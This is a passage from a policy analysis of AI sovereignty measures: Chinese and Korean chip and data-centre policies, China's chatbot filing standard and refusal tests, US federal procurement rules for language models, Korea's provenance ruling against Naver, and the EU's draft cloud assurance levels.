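TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* cites industry experts who say Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules. If the experts were comparing equal amounts of work, *k* lies between 1.3 and 1.5, and a domestic user with half-price power has a smaller power bill than an Nvidia user. SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.5 compares Huawei's system with the much newer NVL72, and at that ratio the domestic user pays a quarter more even with half-price power. Chinese companies cannot legally import the NVL72, so the H20 is the fairer comparison for a site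 inside China.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* gives a discounted price of about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which implies about 0.8 yuan before a 50% cut. A server with eight accelerators that draws 10 kilowatts around the clock for four years uses about 350,000 kilowatt-hours, worth 280,000 yuan at the full price. Sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-card H200 server in October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Four years of power would cost less than 5% of the October price and about 14% of the earlier one. Halving that bill makes domestic chips cheaper to run, but the savings would cover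 little of the cost of rewriting software or buying a bigger cluster.

The provinces reportedly added cash grants big enough to run a data centre for about a year, which may have mattered more to operators than the discount. Power is a convenient subsidy for the state to offer. *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025), a note from the policy research firm Trivium China, points out that China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, while the United States has the opposite problem.

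### Exemptions and compliance up to December 2026

China still lets some foreign chips in. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, then one generation behind its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then let private companies buy it for commercial use but barred the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from doing so, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Decoder (2026). Two sources told Reuters that by late January 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy over 400,000 H200s between them, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

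The permission came with a purchase ratio, according to MLex's regulatory news report *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026). At that ratio, a company that ordered 100,000 H200s would also have to buy about 43,000 domestic chips. Beijing was in effect using demand for Nvidia's chips to sell Huawei's, and accepting in exchange that most of the new chips would be foreign.

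Few of the approved chips arrived. The Financial Times reported that the planning commission reviewed each purchase separately, and that ByteDance and Tencent did not receive their first H200s, roughly 10,000 each, until the summer. Regulators directed buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November about 600,000 chips were waiting there, according to two people quoted by CNA. In July the technology publication The Information had reported that officials would permit limited purchases for training but wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Inference is easier than training to move to another software stack.

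Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and the Chinese ministries did not comment, but public statements support some of it. An American trade official told a congressional hearing in mid-July that very few chips had shipped under the American licences, and Nvidia later confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

The market has still shifted substantially toward domestic chips. According to Baptista and Pan, the research company IDC counted about 2 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its share fell to 34%. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, or 28% of the market. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together held another 19%. Because IDC counts chips, the domestic companies' shares probably overstate how much of the computing their chips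 do.

Local developers kept planning to use Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, and found projects reportedly worth over 23 billion yuan that relied on restricted Nvidia processors. Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* lists the main ones. In Shaanxi, a subsidiary of the state-owned engineering group Sinomach won a contract on a 3 billion yuan centre that specified H100 and H200 chips. In Jilin, a government prospectus described a centre that would combine H100s with Chinese chips. Gansu and Inner Mongolia, which offer cheap power to users of domestic chips, also had Nvidia projects. In July 2026, a consortium led by a state-owned builder won the Gansu contract,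 for a centre with about 3,072 Nvidia processors.

None of this proves that anyone broke the guidance. The total includes plans that may not be carried out, and it counts buildings and power systems as well as chips. The tender documents do not show that the Gansu processors arrived. A state-owned builder can work on a site that has no state funding, and the Jilin developer expected bank loans to cover about 80% of its costs. Still, officials would be unlikely to publish a prospectus for a centre full of H100s if they thought a strict national ban applied to it. Either the guidance is narrower than the headlines suggested, or regulators tolerate many exceptions.

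In late 2026, Tencent was considering shifting as much as half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes, according to people quoted by The Straits Times. The companies were responding to the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad, not to a new order from Beijing. The same people warned that Chinese factories could not keep up with demand.

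### South Korea's three tenders

South Korea wanted a national computing centre outside the Seoul area that would rent AI computing power to companies, universities and research institutes. It also wanted customers for Korean neural processing units (NPUs), which are accelerators designed specifically for AI. It therefore set a target for half of the centre's AI chips to be domestic by 2030. No consortium applied to the first call, which closed in May 2025, or to the second, which closed on 13 June. In September the Ministry of Science and ICT tried again with different terms.

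| Term | First two calls | Third call |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 50% by 2030 | Bidders propose their own plan |
| State share of the operating company | 51% | Below 30% |
| Put option for the state | Yes | No |
| Investment tax credit | 1–10% | 15–25% |
| Consortia that applied | None | One |

The put option obliged the private partners to buy out the state's stake, with interest, if the company went into liquidation. The state capped its investment at 200 billion won in a project costing several trillion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*. The private partners would have supplied most of the money, held a minority of the shares and covered the state's losses as well as their own.

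The ministry changed all these terms at once, so it is impossible to tell from the tenders how much the chip target discouraged bidders. The complaints the newspaper reported in June were about liability and poor profits, and the industry insider it quoted did not mention chips. This is only weak evidence that the target was not the main obstacle, since companies may have objected to it privately or not yet begun to worry about it.

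The government continued to support domestic chipmakers when it dropped the quota. It committed 252.8 billion won in 2025 to bringing Korean AI chips to market, and promised to create public demand for them and build large test sites, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. This shifted the cost of promoting the chips from the centre's operator to taxpayers.

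The only bidder was a consortium led by Samsung SDS that includes Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT. The ministry confirmed it as operator on 11 May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. The public side put up 116 billion of the operating company's 400 billion won in capital, or 29%. Construction began on 3 August. *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reported that the consortium's original proposal used Nvidia's B200, but the final choice of chips remains open. Domestic NPUs will get a research zone for prototypes, then a zone for running commercial services on those that pass testing.

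### Assured demand, security and cost

The industrial case for a quota is that chipmakers need customers before they can make good chips. Sales pay for the next design, and programmers write software for the chips that many data centres own, which makes those chips more useful to the next buyer. Nvidia has benefited from this process for years, and a quota is meant to start it for a rival. Consistent with this argument, nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more in early 2026 than a year before, and DeepSeek is among the developers that have announced model versions for domestic chips. But American controls were cutting Nvidia's supply over the same period, and a company that cannot get Nvidia's chips will turn to Huawei with or without a quota.

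Assured demand also does little when factories are already full. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, so requiring state-funded sites to use domestic chips mainly affects who gets them. If more accelerators go to provincial computing centres, DeepSeek has to wait longer for its own. Guaranteed orders could persuade manufacturers to expand over several years, but they would need foreign equipment, and the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to sell China less of it.

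Security arguments have carried more weight since Washington's rule of November 2026 showed how quickly a foreign government can restrict computing power that companies were counting on. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told The Straits Times that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of American executives. Domestic chips reduce exposure to foreign restrictions inside the data centre but not further up the supply chain, as TSMC's suspended orders and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory show. The Chinese regulator's other concern, that Nvidia's processors are vulnerable, is harder to judge because FDD's account of the September order mentions no specific flaw.

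The main drawback is slower and more expensive computing. When the American rule cut into rented Nvidia capacity, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its competitor Moonshot AI warned that the time between major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. These problems give an idea of what would happen if Beijing made every laboratory rely on domestic chips now. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that only builds applications on existing models, who said such companies had felt little effect so far. However, the article also reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips. Alibaba has an interest in promoting those chips, but his statement suggests that a company with enough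 engineers and its own hardware can overcome the software barrier.

Until November 2026, Chinese laboratories could also avoid Beijing's chip rules by renting computing power abroad, because the rules apply only to machines in China. Wang estimates that overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this rented capacity to nearly triple in 2027, to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. Renting a cluster in Malaysia became more attractive as domestic requirements raised costs in China. By restricting those rentals, Washington has made Beijing's requirement harder to avoid than Beijing could have made it alone. South Korean companies did not need a workaround, because nobody could oblige them to bid.

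## Requiring models to meet national standards

A government can also set terms for the model, even when every chip in the data centre is foreign. Conduct rules govern what a hosted model does or says, such as requiring it to refuse certain questions, while provenance rules govern where the model or its weights came from. A model can satisfy one kind of rule and break the other. If a Korean company fine-tuned a Chinese model to behave as Korean law required, the weights would still come from China, and a model trained from scratch in Seoul could still break Korean conduct rules.

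### How a company files a chatbot in China

China's main conduct rules for chatbots are its Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most public chatbots, must go through the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

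*What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, explains that a company needs a full filing if it develops, fine-tunes or itself deploys a model, but a lighter registration if its app only calls a model that has already completed filing. A start-up that runs an open-weight model on its own servers would therefore need a full filing, whoever made the model.

In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise reconstructed China's pre-launch procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company typically starts with an ordinary algorithm registration, largely a formality. For a public product, it then submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts that let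 the regulator's provincial office question the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and officials test it again. The lawyers disagreed on some details, including whether provincial offices run their own tests or only pass documents to Beijing.

There is no official account of what the testers ask. Sources told the Financial Times in 2024 that many of the questions were about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. The testers also looked at training data and safety procedures.

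Scholars have disagreed over whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang noted that many companies only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators in effect run a licensing system, because they withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them. The repeated rounds of testing support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. Refusals are hard to count because the regulator publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, possibly for a long time.

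The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 190 models by August 2024. By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, with 133 new filings in September and October, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Any live application must display its model's name and filing number. Services that skip the filing procedure risk removal, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content, and app stores must check compliance before listing AI companion services, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, though that figure covers every kind of violation.

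### The standard behind the filing

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out the detailed requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025, following a technical document and a draft in 2024, and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. According to its introduction, however, the standard supports filing, registration and testing, so regulators can treat it as the minimum for a filing. The organisations that drafted it include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

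The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

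Companies first have to control their training data. They may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, inspectors check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data by hand, and 96% must be clean. An automated check must also cover at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be clean. A company that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard doesn't set a ratio. CSET's translators find it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter data measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. In 2024, Alibaba argued for looser control of training data and, where risks remained, more restrictions on output.

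The company then writes three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering risks in the core-values and discrimination groups. The third has at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. This third bank prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every question about China.

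The standard applies its 90% safety mark to model-generated content, which it defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A company therefore cannot meet the mark by adding a keyword filter to a model that often produces unsafe content. The standard also requires filters and human monitors, but the company has to train the desired behavior into the model's weights. If it publishes those weights, they retain the effects of that training.

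Most of the 2,000 risk questions test subjects other than politics. A bank of the minimum size needs only 50 questions on each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 in all. A model that failed half of those and answered everything else safely would score about 90%, just enough to pass. The separate refusal test has a higher pass mark, which makes such a model much less likely to pass overall.

### An illustrative example: failing twice

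The results in this example are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks come from the standard. A company tests a Chinese-language chatbot with questions drawn at random from its question banks.

| Test | Questions drawn | Needed to pass | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 safe | 941 | 968 | 957 |
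| Safe answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 safe | 952 | 971 | 963 |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 279 | 294 | 289 |
| Questions it must answer | 300 | At most 15 refused | 6 | 21 | 12 |
| Result | | All four | Fail | Fail | Pass |

On the first attempt, the chatbot gives safe answers about 94% of the time but refuses only 93% of the questions it must refuse. After the company fine-tunes it on more refusals, it refuses 98% of the forbidden questions but also 7% of the harmless ones, such as a request for the dates of a dynasty. Further training on harmless questions about China brings both refusal rates within the limits. The company then submits its documents, and the regulator begins its own testing.

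A model near the 95% pass mark can pass or fail by chance. If 300 questions are drawn at random from a large bank, a model that would refuse 95% of the bank fails about 43% of the time, while one that would refuse 97% fails only about 2% of the time. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises clients to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and to write 5,000 to 10,000 risk questions instead of 2,000. NetEase said that provincial regulators often demand more than the standard. Bit Wise was describing the 2024 draft, which had the same 95% mark.

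Outside tests suggest that the pass marks are hard to reach, although none uses the official questions. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) put 9,415 Chinese safety questions to four Chinese models. Qwen3.5 gave safe answers 89% of the time, MiniMax-M2.5 87%, DeepSeek-V3.2 76% and Kimi-K2.5 72%. None reached 90%, but a harder question bank would lower every score. Kimi-K2.5 refused almost a third of the questions, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2, yet gave more unsafe answers, so refusing more questions does not by itself make a model safer.

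American models would have much further to go on refusals. *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI used in education, found that Chinese models refused 94.7% to 99.7% of the questions it expected them to refuse, while American models refused 39.5% to 50.4%. Some of those questions concern region-specific harms, which developers in the two countries can be expected to treat differently. But when the testers tried to manipulate the models, GPT-5.4 withstood every attempt and Claude withstood 90%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%. Bit Wise points out that the standard's question tests do not require deliberate attempts to trick a model, so a company can pass them with a model that yields to such attempts.

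### Company tools, foreign users and foreign providers

A model that a company uses only internally generally falls outside the Chinese rules. The law firm Han Kun (2023) read the Interim Measures this way when they came out, and Sabio gives the same advice. A bank could, for example, run an unfiled model to summarise its own loan documents. The boundary is less certain for products sold to other businesses. Sabio counts companies that sell API access as providers, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators had sometimes applied the rules to products meant for business customers.

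The measures apply to services for the public within China, whatever the user's nationality. A Chinese company would not have to file a chatbot that serves only people in Brazil, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. Chinese conduct rules can still affect foreign users, because a company may offer everyone the same model. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested this with three Chinese chatbots, setting each account's location to New York and its language to simplified Chinese, and found that all three kept strictly to official positions on China's political system and territorial claims. A user writing in English might have received different answers.

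Foreign companies that serve the Chinese public have to file too. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Article 92 of a draft revision of China's general rules on internet services would more broadly require foreign organisations to obey Chinese law when they provide internet services into the mainland, and Article 59 would require the texts used to train AI to conform to socialist core values. Public comment on the draft closed on 2 August 2026.

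The current filing rules depend more on whom a model serves than on where it runs. The draft would give infrastructure companies a larger part in enforcement. Under Article 14 of the text that Xinhua published, companies that connect services to the internet would have to check each customer's official approval number and could not serve anyone without one. The regulator could then reach a very large number of websites and apps by supervising a limited number of access providers.

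The standard requires a company to repeat its safety assessment after an important update, but does not define "important". Officials who tested a model through an account would also need a way to tell if the company later replaced the model.

### The American government as a customer

On 23 July 2025, the day he revoked the Biden order on federal sites, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts and must acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

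The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, told agencies how to carry out the order on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include contract terms on the two principles in every new request for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. National-security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the terms there too. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

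Under the American guidance, which has no question bank or pass mark, an agency must request at least the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, instructions for users and a channel for complaints. For riskier uses, the agency can also ask for the developer's standing instructions to the model, the kinds of output its filters block and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding the model's weights.

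An agency's main sanction is commercial. It can make payment conditional on compliance and terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. The White House's text of the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also provides for charging the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. These terms bind companies that want federal business, but they do not apply to the chatbots those companies offer the public. OMB states that the guidance does not govern regulation of AI outside the agencies. The nearest Chinese equivalent would be a rule for ministries' own chatbots.

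The word "intentionally" makes the neutrality principle difficult to enforce. If a model leans to one side on taxation, the cause may be a deliberate choice, its training data or the way the user phrased the question. An agency sees only the answer and the vendor's documents. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. By contrast, officials in China can measure whether a model gives the expected answers, but a high score means only that the model conforms to the state's list.

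An agency that obtains an open-weight model under a free open-source licence need not apply the contract terms, presumably because there is often no vendor to sign them. OMB still tells the agency to check the model against the principles before use.

Under the guidance, an agency can also ask a developer to list any changes it made to a model to comply with regulation by a government other than the American one. A company that trained its model to pass the Chinese refusal test and then offered the same model to a federal department could have to disclose that. The agency can request details of any training done outside the United States, including the country and type of activity. OMB does not make foreign training a ground for rejection, so this is a duty to disclose provenance rather than a rule restricting it.

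### South Korea's independent model project

South Korea made a model's origin a condition of state support. According to Newsspace (2026), its project to develop independent AI foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt, has a budget of 1.46 trillion won and aims for at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, NC AI and Naver Cloud, and planned to drop the weakest after each evaluation.

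The ministry had planned to eliminate one team in the first round, but on 15 January 2026 it eliminated two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. Venture Square, a Korean start-up news site, reports that NC AI scored too low but that Naver Cloud placed among the four best teams on performance. The ministry rejected Naver because its model failed the project's standard of independence. LG AI Research came first, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

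The problem was the vision encoder in Naver's HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, the component that turns images and video into numbers the rest of the model can process. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* explains that the encoder came from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Critics compared this to borrowing another model's eyes, and argued that taking its weights also meant borrowing part of its intelligence.

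### What a 99.51% match means

The accusation began with a comparison of weights in early January. Critics reported a cosine similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. To calculate it, an engineer writes the weights of the two encoders as two long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, in the same order. The similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

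where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. Identical lists score 1, or 100%. Two independent lists of random numbers centred on zero score close to 0, and with a million numbers in each, chance would rarely push the score above 0.003. Two teams that trained the same design separately from random starting points would normally end up far from 99.51%.

An exact copy would score 100%. If the two lists have the same overall size, a score of 99.51% means that they differ by about a tenth of that size. That would fit a copy that had been trained somewhat further, or a comparison with a slightly different version of Qwen. According to the Asia Business Daily, the government found that Naver had used the encoder weights without modification.

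Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high. Some parts of a model contain numbers that start at 1 and stay close to it throughout training. If two unrelated lists of numbers each average 1 with a typical spread of 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 1 / (1 + 0.1²), or 99%, even though neither was copied. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it gives these lists a score of about 0. The claims against Naver included high values on both measures, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder, so nobody had to rely on the statistics alone.

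A low score would prove much less. An engineer can reorder the units inside a layer, together with their connections, without changing what the model computes. The two lists then no longer line up, and the similarity score drops sharply. A company could also train new weights on a foreign model's answers, which would carry over some of that model's abilities without producing matching numbers.

The ministry's official test therefore concerns how the developer made the model. A team may use open-source material, but as the holder of the training records it must demonstrate that it reinitialised the weights and retrained them on its own data. Reinitialising means replacing the learned numbers with new starting values, usually random ones. A developer can thus copy a foreign model's published arrangement of layers and connections, as long as everything the model has learned comes from the developer's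 own training.

### Naver's defence and the later rounds

Naver argued that it had adopted the encoder to make the whole system work efficiently and that the evaluators should distinguish the encoder from the parts Naver had developed itself. It also told the government that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's. The government did not consider this explanation because Naver gave it after the evaluation had started.

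Naver's position has some merit. If the component was small and replaceable, Korea lost a team that had passed the performance tests because of a dependence that Naver could have ended fairly easily. The encoder file would also have kept working on Korean machines whatever Alibaba did, though Korean reports raised the possibility that Alibaba would withdraw the licence, which could create legal trouble for companies that built products on the model.

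But a rule that allowed minimal borrowing would force evaluators to decide how much is minimal. A small encoder would look harmless if they counted weights, but important if they measured how much worse the model handled images without it. A ban on all borrowed weights is cruder but easier to apply. It also fits a project meant to build Korea's ability to train such models, since a company does not gain that ability by downloading weights. If Naver really had a usable encoder of its own, it could have obeyed the rule with little difficulty.

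The strict rule still left room for dispute. Kim Kyungman, the ministry's director general for AI policy, said evaluators had raised issues about Upstage as well, yet Upstage advanced. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that LG AI Research and SK Telecom also advanced and that the ministry decided to recruit one more team. The eliminated teams could apply. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the ministry allowed ten days for objections and scheduled the second evaluation to finish between June and July. Naver said it respected the government's judgment and was not considering a second attempt, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*.

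Naver still won state work after the ruling. On 3 September 2026 the same ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop a national AI model for cybersecurity. The group of 32 companies and institutions beat a rival led by SK Telecom on the breadth of its partnerships, its technology and its strategy, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Naver could also still sell the rejected model to anyone, because the provenance rule was a condition of one funding programme. The government plans to supply the cybersecurity team with up to 256 Nvidia processors, so a model can count as sovereign in Korea even if it depends on American chips.

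China's technical document of February 2024 required companies that built AI services for the public on somebody else's foundation model to use one that had already completed filing. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still use Llama if it fine-tuned the model enough to pass the tests itself. Bit Wise notes that the draft national standard of May 2024 left the clause out.

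### What companies change for a foreign government

Apple has done a lot to meet Chinese requirements. It announced its AI service, Apple Intelligence, in 2024 and later rebuilt it on Google's Gemini models. But the version for China uses Alibaba's Qwen, and the regulator approved it on 15 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. Reuters reported in August that Apple had also trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. Approval for tablets and laptops followed in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), and Alibaba said Chinese users would receive the features in December.

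The tests gave Apple a strong reason to choose a Chinese model, though no published rule required it to. An American model that refused only half of the forbidden questions would need extensive retraining, while the maker of Qwen had already been through the procedure. Conduct rules can therefore favour domestic models without mentioning where a model comes from. They also cause delays. Chinese iPhone users will get the service about two years after Americans did, according to Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*.

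A company that offers a separate model in each market can satisfy one government without changing what it sells elsewhere. Apple, for example, can meet Chinese refusal requirements in China and leave its American service unchanged. A developer that sells one model worldwide has to choose whose rules to train into it, and under the OMB guidance an American agency can ask what it chose. The cost of a second model is modest for Apple but may be prohibitive for a smaller developer, which could stay out of the market or let a local company adapt its open weights and handle the filing.

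## Certifying the operator: the EU's proposed cloud sovereignty levels

Chip quotas and model standards leave out the company that runs the data centre. That company decides who can log in to the machines, where the backups go and how to respond to an order from a foreign court, so a government may want to set terms for it too. The most detailed plan for this is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law published on 3 June. It would sort cloud services into four assurance levels and require public bodies to buy services at the right level. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the levels as the most contested part of the proposal and traces the idea to SecNumCloud, France's security label for cloud services.

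The Commission worries about dependence on foreign companies, three of which control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

### How American law reaches a server in Frankfurt

The stricter levels respond to laws such as the American CLOUD Act of 2018. American authorities with a warrant or similar legal order can require a cloud provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it possesses or controls, wherever the data are stored. An American company usually controls its European subsidiaries, so an order can cover data on a server in Frankfurt without the German government's agreement.

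The CLOUD Act concerns access to data, but a foreign government can also interrupt a service, for example through sanctions that forbid its companies to serve a particular customer. The European Commission counts both among the risks of foreign control, along with espionage, sabotage and monopoly pricing. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law, mention the extraterritorial reach of other countries' laws but do not name the CLOUD Act.

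### What each level requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the detailed criteria. A service must meet every criterion for its level and for the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Company, equipment and data in the EU | Also staff and technical support | As level 2 | As level 2 |
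| Foreign owner | Allowed | Allowed, if it cannot reach the data or interrupt the service | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved its country | Not allowed |
| Staff | No nationality rule | EU citizens, if the customer requires them | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Software | Current security standards | List of components; audits and an exit plan for foreign software | As level 2 | No foreign control over how components develop |
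| Assessment | Company's own declaration | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |

Level 1 is open to almost any owner, but a foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its owner's country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The annex names no country, but since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. The clause would therefore probably exclude Chinese-owned operators from even the lowest level, while American-owned ones could qualify.

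At level 2, a foreign-owned provider has to show that its owner cannot hamper, interrupt or degrade the service, reach customers' data, or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law. Protecting the data is especially hard for AI. If a ministry encrypts its stored files and alone holds the key, an American order yields only unreadable files. But a chatbot has to work on readable text, so the operator's machines decrypt each question to answer it. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory while they work, but the ministry then has to trust the chip maker, which is usually American too. The annex does not specify which safeguards are enough, so auditors would have to decide.

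Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled companies, however good their safeguards. Auditors would trace shareholders up to the ultimate owners, check who appoints the board and who can veto decisions, and consider commercial and financial ties. A foreign investor with a minority stake and a veto could count as controlling the company. The concessions Microsoft offered in 2025, such as a board of European nationals, might help it at level 2 but would not change who owns it.

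The Commission could still open level 3 to companies from approved countries, under what Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* calls strict conditions. The EU must have formally recognised the country's data protection as adequate. The country must not be able to force cloud providers to disrupt services or apply its sanctions in Europe, or to obstruct their supply of state-of-the-art technology. It must also open its own cloud market and public contracts to EU companies, which gives the EU something to bargain with. The United States would probably fail, since its sanctions bind American companies abroad and it restricts exports of advanced chips. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which the Commission consulted while drafting the act, look like stronger candidates.

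Level 4 has no such exception, and the provider must also show that no foreign state or company controls the design, maintenance or future development of the software components it uses. A German company that runs an American firm's cloud software under licence could reach level 3 if it had the security-relevant code audited and had a plan for replacing the software. It would fail level 4 because the American firm would still decide how the software develops.

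### Who assesses the operator

For level 1, a provider assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. For the other levels, it chooses and pays an independent auditor, whose fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must not have audited the provider under the act in the previous ten years or sold it related services in the year before the audit, and must promise not to sell it such services in the year after. An auditor must review each positive report annually.

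The provider then applies to a national authority, which has 60 days to assess the evidence. If the authority intends to approve the service, the other member states have another 60 days to object. The Commission settles any remaining dispute, and recognition then applies throughout the EU. Small and medium-sized companies skip this procedure at level 1, where every member state accepts their statement automatically.

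Responsibility lies with the authority in the country of the provider's main European establishment, which may not be the host state. If the company behind a Frankfurt data centre runs its European business from Dublin, Irish officials decide its level and enforce the rules. Germany can object during the review and later ask the Irish authority to investigate, but it cannot itself withdraw the recognition. Member states would give up some individual control over operators on their territory in return for one set of rules across a much larger market.

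### Which public contracts need which level

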